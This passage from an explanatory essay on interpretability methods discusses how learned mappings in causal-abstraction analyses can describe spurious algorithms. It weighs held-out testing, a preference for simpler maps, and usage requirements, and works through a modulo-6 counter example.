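The researchers also plotted what happens as the state moves around the two dimensions. For the carry and for gender, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could line up, and the inputs already lay in the region that matched their outputs. Such a plot is a useful check, but right angles are only a sign that two directions are unrelated.

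### Held-out inputs, simplicity and use

One remedy is to test a mapping on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the Pythia experiments, Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the search with one set of names for fitting and another for testing. The reversible map then failed on the untrained model because it had memorised the names used for fitting. On the trained model it stayed perfect, and the linear map still did reasonably well. The paper's discussion makes the failure sound general, but the appendix reports it only for the untrained model.

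Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every bad map. The reversible maps for the untrained same-or-different network worked on new objects because they had learned a general way to compare objects. Parasite features can also generalise. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama short reviews and found a map that let the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called a review positive or negative. On words that weren't used to train the map, it made the intended label 37 times as probable relative to the other.

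Researchers could instead prefer the simplest map that works. This fits the Pythia results, where the trained model needed a much simpler map than the untrained one. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about probes, which may be complex enough to learn the task themselves or too simple to detect information the network represents. Testing maps on untrained networks, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did, at least shows how much the maps can achieve by themselves.

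A ban on non-linear recoding would be both too strict and too lenient. Suppose a mapping assigns some coordinates to one variable and the rest to another. Any reversible recoding within each group, even a non-linear one, leaves every interchange intervention on the variables unchanged, because copying a group still copies the same information. Mixing the groups can change the algorithm, as the recoding between circuits M and M\* does when it replaces D2 with "D1 equals D2". But researchers can't ban all mixing of neurons, because the trained same-or-different network needed a rotation, which mixes them.

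The most direct remedy for parasite features is to require that the network use every part included in an account. The inert gender neuron fails this test. The carry dimensions appear to fail it too, since the model adds almost as well without them. M\* also fails for the network with a spare copy of the first comparison, because D1 corresponds to the copy that the rest of the network doesn't use.

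### Two descriptions that need no recoding

None of these restrictions removes both exact descriptions of the counter modulo 6. We can build the counter from five neurons and an output layer. Two neurons alternate, tracking the remainder modulo 2, and the other three pass activity around in a circle, tracking the remainder modulo 3. The output layer combines the two groups to show a number from 0 to 5.

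The description of this network modulo 2 uses the first two neurons, and the description modulo 3 uses the other three. Neither requires any recoding or fitting, and both hold for every state and every swap between runs. The network cannot show the right number without both groups of neurons.

To exclude these descriptions, we would need the stronger requirement that an account include every part the network uses to produce its output. Only the pair of remainders would meet that requirement. It would also exclude the shortened same-or-different circuits, which keep one comparison, but not the full circuit M.

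This demand is a decision about what to call an algorithm, and is separate from any limit on how much a mapping may transform the network's states. It suits someone who wants to explain the whole output, but the first two neurons are enough to fully explain why the counter alternates between odd and even.
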